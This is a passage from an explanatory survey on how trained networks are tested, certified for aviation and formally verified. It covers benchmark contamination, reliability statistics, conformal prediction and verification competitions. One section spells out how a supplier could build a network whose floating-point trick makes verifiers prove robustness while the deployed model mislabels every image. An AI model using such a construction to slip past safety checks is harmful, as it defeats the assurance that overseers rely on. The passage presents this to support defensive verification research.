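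A further difficulty with language models is that developers train them on much of the public web, which may include the test and its answers. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real faults in open-source Python programs, which a model has to fix without seeing the tests used to check its work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed the 138 problems that one of the company's models had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. In one, the tests required a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentioned, so correct solutions without it failed.

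The flawed problems make up about 16 per cent of the full set, so a model that worked only from the descriptions might never score much above 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent. Leaked answers, on the other hand, raised scores. OpenAI tested models from three companies, and each could reproduce fixes or details of problem descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

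OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but retracted the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and software engineers identified 249. The best pass rate had climbed from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. A pass rate of 80.3 per cent is 587 tasks, but even the lower count of broken tasks leaves only 531 sound ones, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. OpenAI competes on these tests itself, but it published examples from SWE-bench Verified that outsiders can check. Unlike the ImageNet study, neither audit established whether the models would keep their ranking on sound, unseen problems.

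### Good averages and rare failures

One strength of this practice is that deep learning experiments are unusually easy to design and replicate, as Simon and colleagues note. Shared code and public data let other groups rerun doubtful claims, and reruns of the methods said to double training speed found gains of only 10 to 40 per cent. The AlgoPerf organisers could carry out about 4,000 training runs, while the landing solver had three flights on NASA's test rocket. Experiments can also settle questions that theory leaves open, such as whether Adam's known failures to converge do any harm in ordinary training.

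The procedure improves average performance on cases like those in the test. Developers choose the settings, components and algorithms that raise that average, and rare cases contribute little to it. One of the image tasks that Akhtar and colleagues used had between 4 and 450 training images per category. Muon raised overall accuracy on this task by 7.4 percentage points, but when the researchers measured the rare categories separately, they found that accuracy on those had risen by only 2.1 points.

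Engineers can't design tests for failures they haven't thought of. A network that mistook a red light for green after a one-pixel change could still have scored very well on ordinary photographs. If a network fails on one image in 100,000, a test of 10,000 images has a 90 per cent chance of including no failures. In a service that processes a million images a day, the network would fail about ten times daily.

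## What testing and statistics can guarantee

A test without a single failure still limits how often a system can be failing, provided that later cases resemble the tested ones.

### Three divided by the number of trials

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. If the failure rate were any higher, n trials would pass without a failure less than one time in twenty. After seeing no failures in n trials, engineers therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most 3/n.

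For a network that classified all 10,000 test digits correctly, the upper limit on the error rate would be 0.03 per cent. The landing solver's three flights on NASA's test rocket are too few to rule out even a high failure rate. The approximation 3/n is poor for so few trials, and the exact formula gives an upper limit of 63 per cent.

Aviation regulators expect any catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To support a claim of that reliability by testing alone, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for a single copy of the system. Ten thousand copies running day and night would still take 34 years, and engineers would have to start again whenever they changed the software.

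In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli conclude from similar arithmetic that statistical methods cannot establish such low failure rates. They also examine proposed shortcuts, including extrapolation from debugging. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent over six successive versions. If that trend continued, the program would reach a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights once programmers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

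Another shortcut is to have three teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make similar mistakes. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. For more reliable programs, nobody can test whether failures are independent. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independence implies a joint failure about every three billion hours. If the versions actually fail together every ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure.

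The obstacle is less severe for slow systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program that receives one input a day, each testable in a tenth of a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing for the same target. A flight control system, by contrast, reads ten or more inputs a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He warns that standards are therefore unlikely to require it, so engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

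The same arithmetic limits what anyone can claim for formal verification. Experiments can compare it with voting among versions when failures are fairly common. Butler and Finelli point out that at a rate of one failure per billion hours, the choice between the two has to rest on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments.

Even a very long record applies only to the conditions in which engineers collected it. The Ariane 5 rocket reused navigation software that had worked on Ariane 4. On its first flight, in 1996, Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4 had, which made a value in the software too large for the memory reserved for it, and the rocket was lost about 40 seconds after launch. An adversary can do more damage than a change in conditions. If a system fails on one input in a billion and an attacker finds that input, the attacker can submit it every time.

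### Evidence about how the software was built

Since testing can't reach the target, aviation relies largely on evidence about the development process. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, assigns software a level from A to E according to the worst effect a failure could have, with A for failures that could be catastrophic. The standard requires more evidence of careful work at higher levels but doesn't attach a failure rate to any level.

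Engineers write down requirements, show which requirement each piece of code serves, and test the code against every requirement. They also measure coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. Suppose level A code contains the decision "if the altitude is below 50 feet and the wheels are down". The tests must show that changing the altitude alone can change the outcome, and that changing the wheel position alone can too.

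A supplement on formal methods, DO-333, lets engineers replace some reviews and tests with proofs. They have to justify that the analysis method is sound, meaning it never declares a false property proven, and they still have to run tests on the real hardware. Airbus used proofs in place of some unit tests for the A380 before the supplement appeared.

This kind of evidence makes mistakes less likely, but it doesn't quantify those that remain. It also depends on the requirements being right. In both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a flight control function repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor. The design allowed the function to act on a single sensor, so tracing the code back to the requirements would not have exposed the flaw.

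### Why trained weights break the tracing

According to Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, certification requires developers to connect every function of the software to a documented requirement. In ordinary code, a programmer can point to the line that enforces a speed limit, but nobody can identify which of the digit network's 11,935 weights serve a requirement to recognise a 7 with a bar through it.

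Coverage also stops being informative. The digit network's program multiplies, adds and applies a fixed curve in the same order for every image, so a single image exercises all of it. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note that one test case can therefore achieve 100 per cent coverage. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which would all have to certify such components.

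European and American regulators were still working out what to ask for instead in September 2026. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover evidence about data, training and performance, as well as human oversight and explanations for users. EASA (2026) insists that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March and that the agency had yet to respond to them. A further proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

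Meanwhile, EASA can approve individual applications under special conditions. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it would at first accept only networks that learn from labelled examples and finish learning before they are installed, and would accept none in components at level A or B. EASA says its draft guidance of June 2026 also addresses reinforcement learning and operations with no human user present.

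In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has worked case by case. Collins Aerospace proposed a small network that recommends cruising altitudes, which is a level D function because the pilot makes the decision. Collins documented the network's design, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on a method for showing that the network complied with existing rules. General rules don't appear imminent, because the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on 28 September 2026, though that list would not show earlier work.

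Industry and regulators are also writing a joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers systems only up to level C and excludes networks that keep learning in service. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. Publication was due in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA finds the draft too concerned with the development process and wants evidence about the finished network, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly.

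The FAA is thus asking for measurements, which aviation had largely given up using to prove the reliability of its most critical software. Measurements are more useful at the levels under discussion. At level C, a failure should occur no more than about once in 100,000 hours, so the 3/n rule requires 300,000 hours without a failure. A hundred copies running in parallel could complete those hours in about four months.

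Other industries have made uneven progress. Fink, Adiego and colleagues note in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* that IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard, does not consider neural networks for plant safety systems. They name a few newer standards, including one for cars, that address machine learning and recommend formal methods where the risk is high.

### Bounds on the error for new cases

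Under the European guidance, applicants are asked for generalisation bounds. A generalisation bound limits, with a stated probability, how much worse a network can do on new cases than on its training examples. The usual bounds assume that the training examples and the new cases are independent draws from the same distribution.

A model's results on its training examples tend to overstate how well it will do on new ones, because training selects the weights that do well on those particular examples. Selection also makes the best of 20 useless changes look like an improvement.

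The simplest bound corrects for this by counting. Take one network, fixed in advance, and n examples. The chance that its error rate on the examples is more than ε below its true error rate is at most e^(−2nε²). If training chooses among N possible networks, the chance that any of them looks this much too good is at most N times as large. Setting that product to 5 per cent and solving for ε gives

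true error ≤ training error + √((ln N + 3.0) / 2n)

With 95 per cent probability, this holds for all N networks at once, and so for whichever one training selects.

A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has 32 million bits, so N is 2 to the power of 32 million and ln N is about 22.2 million. With 50,000 training examples, the square root is 14.9. The bound is then correct but vacuous, because it allows an error rate of 1,490 per cent. Reducing the gap to 0.1 would take 1.1 billion examples.

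Counting the networks more cleverly doesn't solve the problem. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 with random ones. Standard networks learned these labels almost perfectly, but were wrong on about 90 per cent of new images, no better than random guessing among ten categories. A bound that depends only on the network's layout and the number of examples must hold for these networks too, so it must allow a gap of about 0.9 between the error rates on training images and new ones.

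A useful bound must therefore depend on the weights that training found. One approach is compression, in which researchers fix an encoding before they see the data and then look for a short description of a network that still performs well. There are only 2^10,000 descriptions of 10,000 bits, which reduces the gap to 0.26. If the compressed network gets 2 per cent of its training examples wrong, its true error rate is at most 28 per cent. A network that has memorised random labels can't be compressed this far, because 50,000 random choices among ten labels contain about 166,000 bits of information.

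In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used a related method, which allows for noise in the weights, to prove that a network that sorted MNIST digits into low and high ones had an error rate of at most 16 per cent. Its measured error was about 3 per cent.

A held-out test does much better because the network is fixed before anyone looks at the test items, so N is 1. With 10,000 items, the margin is √(3.0 / 20,000), or about 0.012, at 95 per cent confidence:

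| Evidence | Examples | Margin added to the measured error |
|---|---|---|
| Training error, one million 32-bit weights | 50,000 | 14.9 |
| Training error, compressed to 10,000 bits | 50,000 | 0.26 |
| Error on a held-out test | 10,000 | 0.012 |

The last figure doesn't depend on the size of the network. Comparing 1,000 networks on the same test raises the margin only modestly, to 0.022, if developers choose the networks beforehand. The calculation doesn't apply if they design each network after seeing the previous one's score, because the candidates then depend on the test. The margin also doesn't show whether the test measures the right thing. OpenAI's audits of coding tests, for example, found broken tasks.

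An applicant who can set aside 10,000 representative cases therefore gets a much tighter limit from testing than from compression bounds. However, compression bounds partly explain why large networks generalise at all.

### Bounds for language models

Language models have more data per weight than the network in the example. Chinchilla had 20 training tokens per weight. If four bits per weight were enough to describe such a model, the counting formula would give a gap of √(4 × 0.693 / 40), or 0.26, at any model size. But the formula assumes that examples are independent, and consecutive tokens in a text depend on each other.

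Sanae Lotfi and colleagues avoided this problem in 2024 by treating whole documents as the examples. They trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 in a form that compresses well, and proved that its average loss on new documents was at most 12.1 bits per token. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 15.6 bits, so the bound is not vacuous, but it is very loose. It corresponds to a typical probability of about one in 4,500 for the right token, while a model with a loss of 3.00 on the scale used for scaling laws gives it about one in 20.

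Later that year, Lotfi and colleagues published bounds that treat each token as an example, and obtained informative results for models with up to 70 billion parameters. In 2025 Marc Finzi and colleagues tightened this kind of bound and showed why it improves with model size. When the ratio of tokens to weights stays constant, larger models' losses vary less from token to token, and rounding their weights reduces their accuracy less.

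The token-level bounds only compare the tokens that followed each passage in the training text with those that might have followed the same passages. They don't limit the model's loss on a new document, and neither kind of bound limits how often the model's answers are false.

Guarantees from compression bounds and held-out tests can fail badly when the data change. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet's rebuilt test set, about ten times the margin of error for 10,000 test items. The guarantees also cover only average performance, so an adversary can look for inputs that random sampling almost never produces, such as the red light with one altered pixel.

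Theorists have asked whether a similar bound could apply to errors anywhere near a typical input. Kwiatkowska cites a proof that no non-trivial concept can be learned this robustly without assumptions about the distribution. Efficient robust learning is possible for simple concepts and some well-behaved distributions, such as a uniform one.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction attaches a range to each prediction so that the range contains the right answer with a chosen probability. It works with any network, though the ranges will be wide if the network is bad.

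Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car ahead from a camera image, and engineers want to give each estimate a range that contains the true distance 90 per cent of the time. They collect 999 calibration images that were not used in training, measure the true distance for each and record the size of the network's error. If the 900th smallest error is 4 metres, the system reports every new estimate with a range of plus or minus 4 metres.

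The proof is short. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 900 in 1,000 chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case it is no larger than the 900th calibration score and the true distance lies within the range. In general, with n calibration cases and a permitted miss rate of α, engineers use the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and

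P(the range contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α

The images need not be independent. They only need to be exchangeable, which means that every order of the 1,000 images is equally likely.

The same method works for classification. The score can be 1 minus the probability the network assigned to the correct label. If the 900th score is 0.7, the system returns every label with a probability of at least 0.3, which may be one label, several or none.

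The 90 per cent is an average over calibration sets as well as over new images. For a particular set of 999 images, actual coverage will usually be between 88 and 92 per cent. Very low miss rates also require a lot of data, because position (n + 1)(1 − α) must not exceed n. A miss rate of one in a billion would require almost a billion calibration cases, so conformal prediction does not overcome the limits of testing.

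Average coverage can also hide poor coverage for a particular group. Suppose nine in ten images come from daytime driving, and the ranges contain the true value for 95 per cent of those but for only 45 per cent of the night images. Overall coverage is still the promised 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 45 = 90 per cent. Engineers can restore the guarantee for each group by calibrating day and night separately, but they have to know which groups matter and collect enough cases of each. Theorists have proved that, for continuous inputs and without further assumptions about the data, no method can extend the guarantee to every individual image and still give ranges of useful width.

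Fog would break the guarantee by making new images differ from the calibration images. If the errors follow a bell curve and fog doubles their typical size, ranges of plus or minus 4 metres contain the true value only 59 per cent of the time. If engineers know how the mix of conditions has changed, they can compensate by giving more weight to the calibration images that resemble the new ones. An attacker who can choose the images will pick those with errors above 4 metres, so none of the ranges will contain the true value.

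Adaptive conformal prediction responds to change by widening the ranges after a miss and narrowing them slightly after a success. In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proved that, over the long run, the share of misses approaches the target for any sequence of cases, even one chosen by an adversary. Kwiatkowska describes a robot that uses this technique to predict where pedestrians will walk and constructs a safeguard while planning its path. The long-run average still allows several misses in a row, which might come just as a pedestrian steps in front of the robot. The method can also meet its target by sometimes giving a range so wide that it includes every possible answer.

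To rule out an attack on a particular image, engineers need a guarantee of local robustness. Randomised smoothing, a statistical method, can provide one. It takes a vote among a network's answers to many noisy copies of the image and guarantees, with high confidence, that no sufficiently small change to the image will alter the result of the vote.

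## Proving properties of trained networks

Unlike randomised smoothing, which relies on a sample of noisy images, a verifier calculates limits on a network's output for a whole region of inputs at once. It works from an input-output specification, which, like a program's contract, has a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. For local robustness, the precondition usually allows every image whose brightness values each differ from the original's by at most some small ε, and the postcondition requires the original label to keep the highest score. A specification can also be written without a starting example. For instance, it might require a network that estimates how long an aircraft part will last to give an answer within a set range whenever the sensor readings lie within given ranges.

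The verifier returns a proof or a counterexample, or it runs out of time. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a proof has to cover infinitely many inputs.

### Three ways to bound a small network

Many networks use units that compute ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Take the network

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1

and the property that y is at most 1.5. The property is true, because y is just the size of x and never exceeds 1. A verifier has to establish this from the individual units.

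Interval arithmetic gives each unit a lowest and a highest value. Both units lie between 0 and 1, so the upper bound on their sum is 2, which is too loose to prove the property. The calculation leaves out the fact that the two units can't both equal 1 for the same x.

A linear relaxation keeps track of x by replacing each ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. Between −1 and 1, the line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1) will do, so

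ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

When the verifier adds the two limits, x cancels and y is at most 1. This proves the property.

Splitting on the sign of x also works, even with interval arithmetic. If x is at least 0, the second unit is 0 and the first equals x, so y is at most 1. If x is negative, the two units swap roles and the limit is the same.

Bound propagation computes limits on a network's values layer by layer. The bounds on one layer determine the range of inputs to each unit in the next, and that range determines the straight lines used to bound the unit's output. Wider ranges make these lines looser. For a ReLU whose input lies between −1 and 1, the upper line is up to 0.5 too high, and for one between −10 and 10 it is up to 5 too high. Loose bounds on one layer widen the ranges in the next, so errors tend to grow with depth.

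Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 is a lower bound on ReLU(z). Suppose the property to prove is that y is at least −0.5. Slopes of 1 and 0 for the two units give y ≥ x, which is too weak because x can be as low as −1. Equal slopes give y ≥ 0, which proves the property. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. This search needs no convergence guarantee, because every permitted slope gives a correct bound and a poor choice only makes the bound looser.

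### Branch and bound

Even the best slopes sometimes fail. The function

t = ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.5)

rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. On the range from −1 to 1, the tightest linear relaxation gives a limit of 0.75, which does not prove that t is at most 0.6. Splitting at x = 0 does. For negative x both units are off and t is 0. For positive x the first unit equals x, and a slope of 0.5 for the second gives t ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

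In branch and bound, the verifier picks a unit whose input could be positive or negative, makes one subproblem for each case, and bounds the network's output in each. It discards the subproblems it can prove and splits the others again. A ReLU network has finitely many patterns of units being on and off, and it is linear within each pattern. With exact arithmetic, the process therefore eventually proves or disproves the property, but 50 undecided units can have over a thousand trillion patterns.

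α,β-CROWN handles the condition that a hidden unit is on by giving it a non-negative multiplier β and adding it to the bound, much as the dual of a linear programme does with constraints. It does this because, in a deep network, the condition doesn't simply narrow the range of the inputs.

Much of the recent progress comes from reducing the number of subproblems. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, uses linear bounds to remove the part of a region already proved safe. In the example above, a slope of 0 for the second unit gives t ≤ (x + 1)/2, which is at most 0.6 for every x up to 0.2. The verifier can discard those inputs, and one more bound on the rest proves the property without any split. Davis (2026) added lookahead to α,β-CROWN and another verifier, so that they evaluate possible splits before choosing one, and found consistent speed-ups.

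### Why the exact problem is hard

3-SAT is the famously difficult problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has a form such as "A or B or not C". Any 3-SAT problem can be rewritten as a question about a ReLU network.

To build the network, let each input be 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause above, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Inputs between 0 and 1 have to count as invalid, which the network can arrange by computing

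ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

for every input x. This is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. If the network adds up all these terms, some input brings the total to 0 exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the total stays above 0 would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and most theorists believe that no algorithm can. This makes exact verification NP-hard.

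The worst case is a poor guide to ordinary performance, as it is for the simplex method. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results on 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled all of them. Another verifier, PyRAT, found all 50 counterexamples but proved only 9 of the 50 true properties.

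### The 2025 competition

Researchers have held this competition every year since 2020. In 2025, seven tools completed it, on 16 main and 9 additional benchmarks. Each benchmark is a set of related instances, and each instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The organisers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost and allowed at most six hours per benchmark. Teams had to choose their settings before the final test sets became public. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

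α,β-CROWN won, as it had every year since 2021. It solved 2,575 instances in the main benchmarks, proving 1,493 properties and refuting 1,082. Across all the benchmarks, the networks ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million. These are some of its results:

| Network | Weights | Property | Proven | Refuted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor | 275 | Lyapunov conditions hold in part of the state space | 68 | 12 | 80 |
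| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | Label is the same for a range of similar sentences | 433 | 647 | 1,080 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label survives brightness changes of 1/255 | 125 | 0 | 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Label survives small brightness changes | 100 | 29 | 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Label survives small changes to selected pixels | 17 | 1 | 18 |

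The properties specified for the largest network were very narrow, with only 18 instances, each about a single photograph, and some allowed just one pixel to change. Other networks had up to 68 million weights but only five inputs that could vary, which makes the input region much easier to split. Another benchmark tested whether a classifier keeps its label when a camera moves, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

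### The results of July 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report another win for α,β-CROWN. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track instances (94 per cent), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The main track had grown to 24 benchmarks, so the total is not comparable with the previous year's. On the CIFAR-100 classifiers, which were in both competitions, the winner solved 160 of 200 instances, up from 129, although the sampled images may have differed. The 94 per cent depends on the choice of benchmarks, since the main track includes only those that at least half the participants voted for.

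Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 solved instances and no wrong answers. Two developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. This is good evidence that AI can write a competitive verifier, but Vibecheck itself has not been proved correct.

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, gives an idea of how much the harder techniques contribute. It searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradient, then tries bound propagation without any splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 per cent as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27 per cent as many. Part of the gap arises because it ran without a graphics processor. But a larger shortfall in proofs is to be expected, because a single counterexample refutes a property, while a proof fails if the bounds are too loose anywhere in the region.

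### False proofs and disputed counterexamples

Verifiers are ordinary programs, so bugs and rounding errors can make them report false proofs. In 2025, the α,β-CROWN team contributed a benchmark of 50 false properties to test for this. The team had planted counterexamples that the usual gradient search would miss. The verifier NeuralSAT reported 12 of the properties as proven, and another verifier, CORA, reported 18.

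The organisers had trouble even counting the mistakes. Some counterexamples broke the property on one machine but not on another, because the two machines rounded differently. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the competition twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of one millionth:

| Tool | Wrong answers, exact scoring | Wrong answers, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
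| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |

NeuralSAT and CORA received points under exact scoring for their 30 proofs of false properties. SobolBox's errors come instead from its method, which samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs and reports a property as proven if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound. When scored with the tolerance, 403 of its wrong answers were about the sentence classifiers, which shows that a failed search can be very unreliable evidence that no counterexample exists.

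Allowing a tolerance on inputs can make a correct proof appear wrong. For example, the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) satisfies y ≤ 1 for every x between −1 and 1. If the organisers also accept x = 1.0000005, that input counts as a counterexample even though a verifier has correctly proved the property. In 2026 they required inputs to meet the specification exactly. If the output of their reference program fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample still earned points but could not count against another tool's proof.

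Under these rules, α,β-CROWN had one wrong answer, nnenum had 58 and NeuralSAT had 94. Agate, a new tool, had 955, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. In the long term, the organisers want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as a linear programming solver does with its multipliers. The verifier itself would then not need to be trusted.

### Proofs about ideal arithmetic

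A checkable proof could still fail to apply to a network in use if it assumes different arithmetic from the machine running the network. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish between bounding the output a network would have with exact numbers and bounding the output a real machine computes. They built networks designed to change their behavior depending on the order and precision of the machine's calculations. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to such networks.

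A simple version of such a network uses the sum 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶, which is 1 in exact arithmetic but 0 on a machine that works from left to right in double precision. An attacker could add a unit h that computes this sum, then add 1,000 × (1 − h) to the score of a wrong label. In exact arithmetic this adds zero, so a proof of robustness for the original network also holds for the altered one. A verifier that computes the sum in the order 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ + 1 also finds h = 1, even if it allows for its own rounding. On the deployed machine h is 0, so the network adds 1,000 to the wrong label's score and chooses that label for every image.

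An honestly trained network is unlikely to contain anything like this. Rounding usually changes its scores by tiny amounts, which matter only when two labels are almost tied. The attack is a more serious concern when a network comes from an untrusted supplier, because that is when a proof of robustness would be most useful. Engineers could fix the order of operations on the deployed machine and verify the network for that exact arithmetic, but Szász and colleagues argue that bounding a machine's real output takes significantly more computation than bounding the ideal one.

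### Randomised smoothing

Smoothing avoids the difficulty of bounding a large network by using only the network's answers. The new classifier, g, returns the winner of the vote among a network f's answers to copies of the image with random noise added to every brightness value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for noise that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If f gives the winning label to a noisy copy with a probability of at least p, no change to the image smaller than

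radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the label that g returns. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve below which a share p of it lies.

Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and f gives the same label to all 100,000 noisy copies. When n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, or 6.9/n with 99.9 per cent confidence. So, with 99.9 per cent confidence, at most about 0.007 per cent of all possible noisy copies would get a different label, and p is at least 0.99993. For that value of p, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 3.8, and multiplying by σ gives a radius of about 1.9.

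Moving the image moves its whole cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, all the copies with a different label lie behind a flat boundary, directly in the path of the move. Since these copies make up 0.007 per cent of the cloud, the boundary must be 3.8 standard deviations from the centre. The winning label keeps its majority until the centre reaches the boundary, which takes a move of 3.8 × 0.5 = 1.9.

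The radius is a straight-line distance over all the brightness values in the image. Turning one pixel from black to white changes its three colour values by 1 each, a distance of √3 (about 1.73). A radius of 1.9 therefore rules out every one-pixel attack, including the kind that turned a red traffic light green. But if an attacker changes all 150,528 values of a typical photograph equally, the guarantee covers a change of only about 1.25 steps per value on a scale of 255. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification of Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes work on asymmetric noise, which can certify regions that extend further in some directions than in others.

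The 99.9 per cent refers to the random noise in the calculation. For each image, the chance that an unlucky sample produces a radius that is too large is at most one in a thousand. The guarantee is about the vote, so the deployed system has to use g, not the original f.

Noise makes images harder to recognise, which lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49 per cent of images at a radius of 0.5, while ordinary networks of the time labelled more than 75 per cent of unaltered images correctly. Stronger noise can give larger radii but lowers accuracy further. Certification is also slow. Certifying one image with 100,000 copies takes 100 seconds if the network processes 1,000 copies a second. If every copy gets the same label, using a million copies would increase the radius only from 1.9 to 2.2. If 1 per cent of copies get a different label, the radius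 falls to about 1.15, and more copies would hardly increase it.

The same procedure can also certify that g gives the same wrong label to every image within some radius of a misclassified image. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses this radius to measure the strength of an attack.

### Training for provability

Networks trained only for accuracy are often impossible to certify, either because counterexamples exist or because the bounds are too loose. Certified training addresses both problems by including the bounds in the loss. In interval bound propagation, for example, the computer calculates the worst scores that interval arithmetic allows near each training image and adjusts the weights so that the correct label still has the highest score. Many methods combine this worst-case loss with an ordinary one.

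Ladner and colleagues give results for networks that Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained with recent methods of this kind. Each had 10,000 test images, and α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per image:

| Images and permitted change in brightness | Accuracy | Correct and provably robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
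| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ordinary networks can label more than 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Provability therefore lowers accuracy by at least 10 points for changes of 2/255 and by almost 40 for changes of 8/255. That loss is not worthwhile if nobody is trying to fool the network. If attackers can alter its inputs, accuracy on unaltered images is the wrong comparison, because changes of 8/255 can usually make an ordinary network misclassify nearly every image.

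The wider CIFAR-10 network is more accurate than the narrower one but has fewer certified images, perhaps partly because the verifier timed out on more of its images. If every timed-out property were true, the wider network would be robust on 74.6 per cent of images and the narrower one on 72.6. Faster verification could show that the wider network is also more robust.

Each of these proofs covers one test image and the images close to it. For new images, the 66 per cent is a statistical estimate, accurate to within about one percentage point if they come from the same source as the test images. A proof for a new image requires another run of the verifier.

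### Small changes and other failures

A common objection is that networks rarely fail because of tiny changes in brightness. Classifiers did worse on ImageNet's rebuilt test set, for example, although nobody had tampered with the images. Snow on a road sign changes its brightness by far more than 2/255, so no certificate for small changes would cover that sign, however good the verifier.

Small changes matter when an adversary is looking for them, as in malware detection. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 131 of the malware benchmark's 150 robustness properties and refuted the other 19. Verification can also cover larger changes. Another benchmark joins a digit classifier to a second network that slants the digits, so the input region covers different kinds of slant rather than individual brightness values. α,β-CROWN proved 65 of its 72 instances and refuted the other 7. These proofs cover only the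 slanted images that the second network can produce, so that network is part of the system model, and somebody has to check how well it represents real handwriting.

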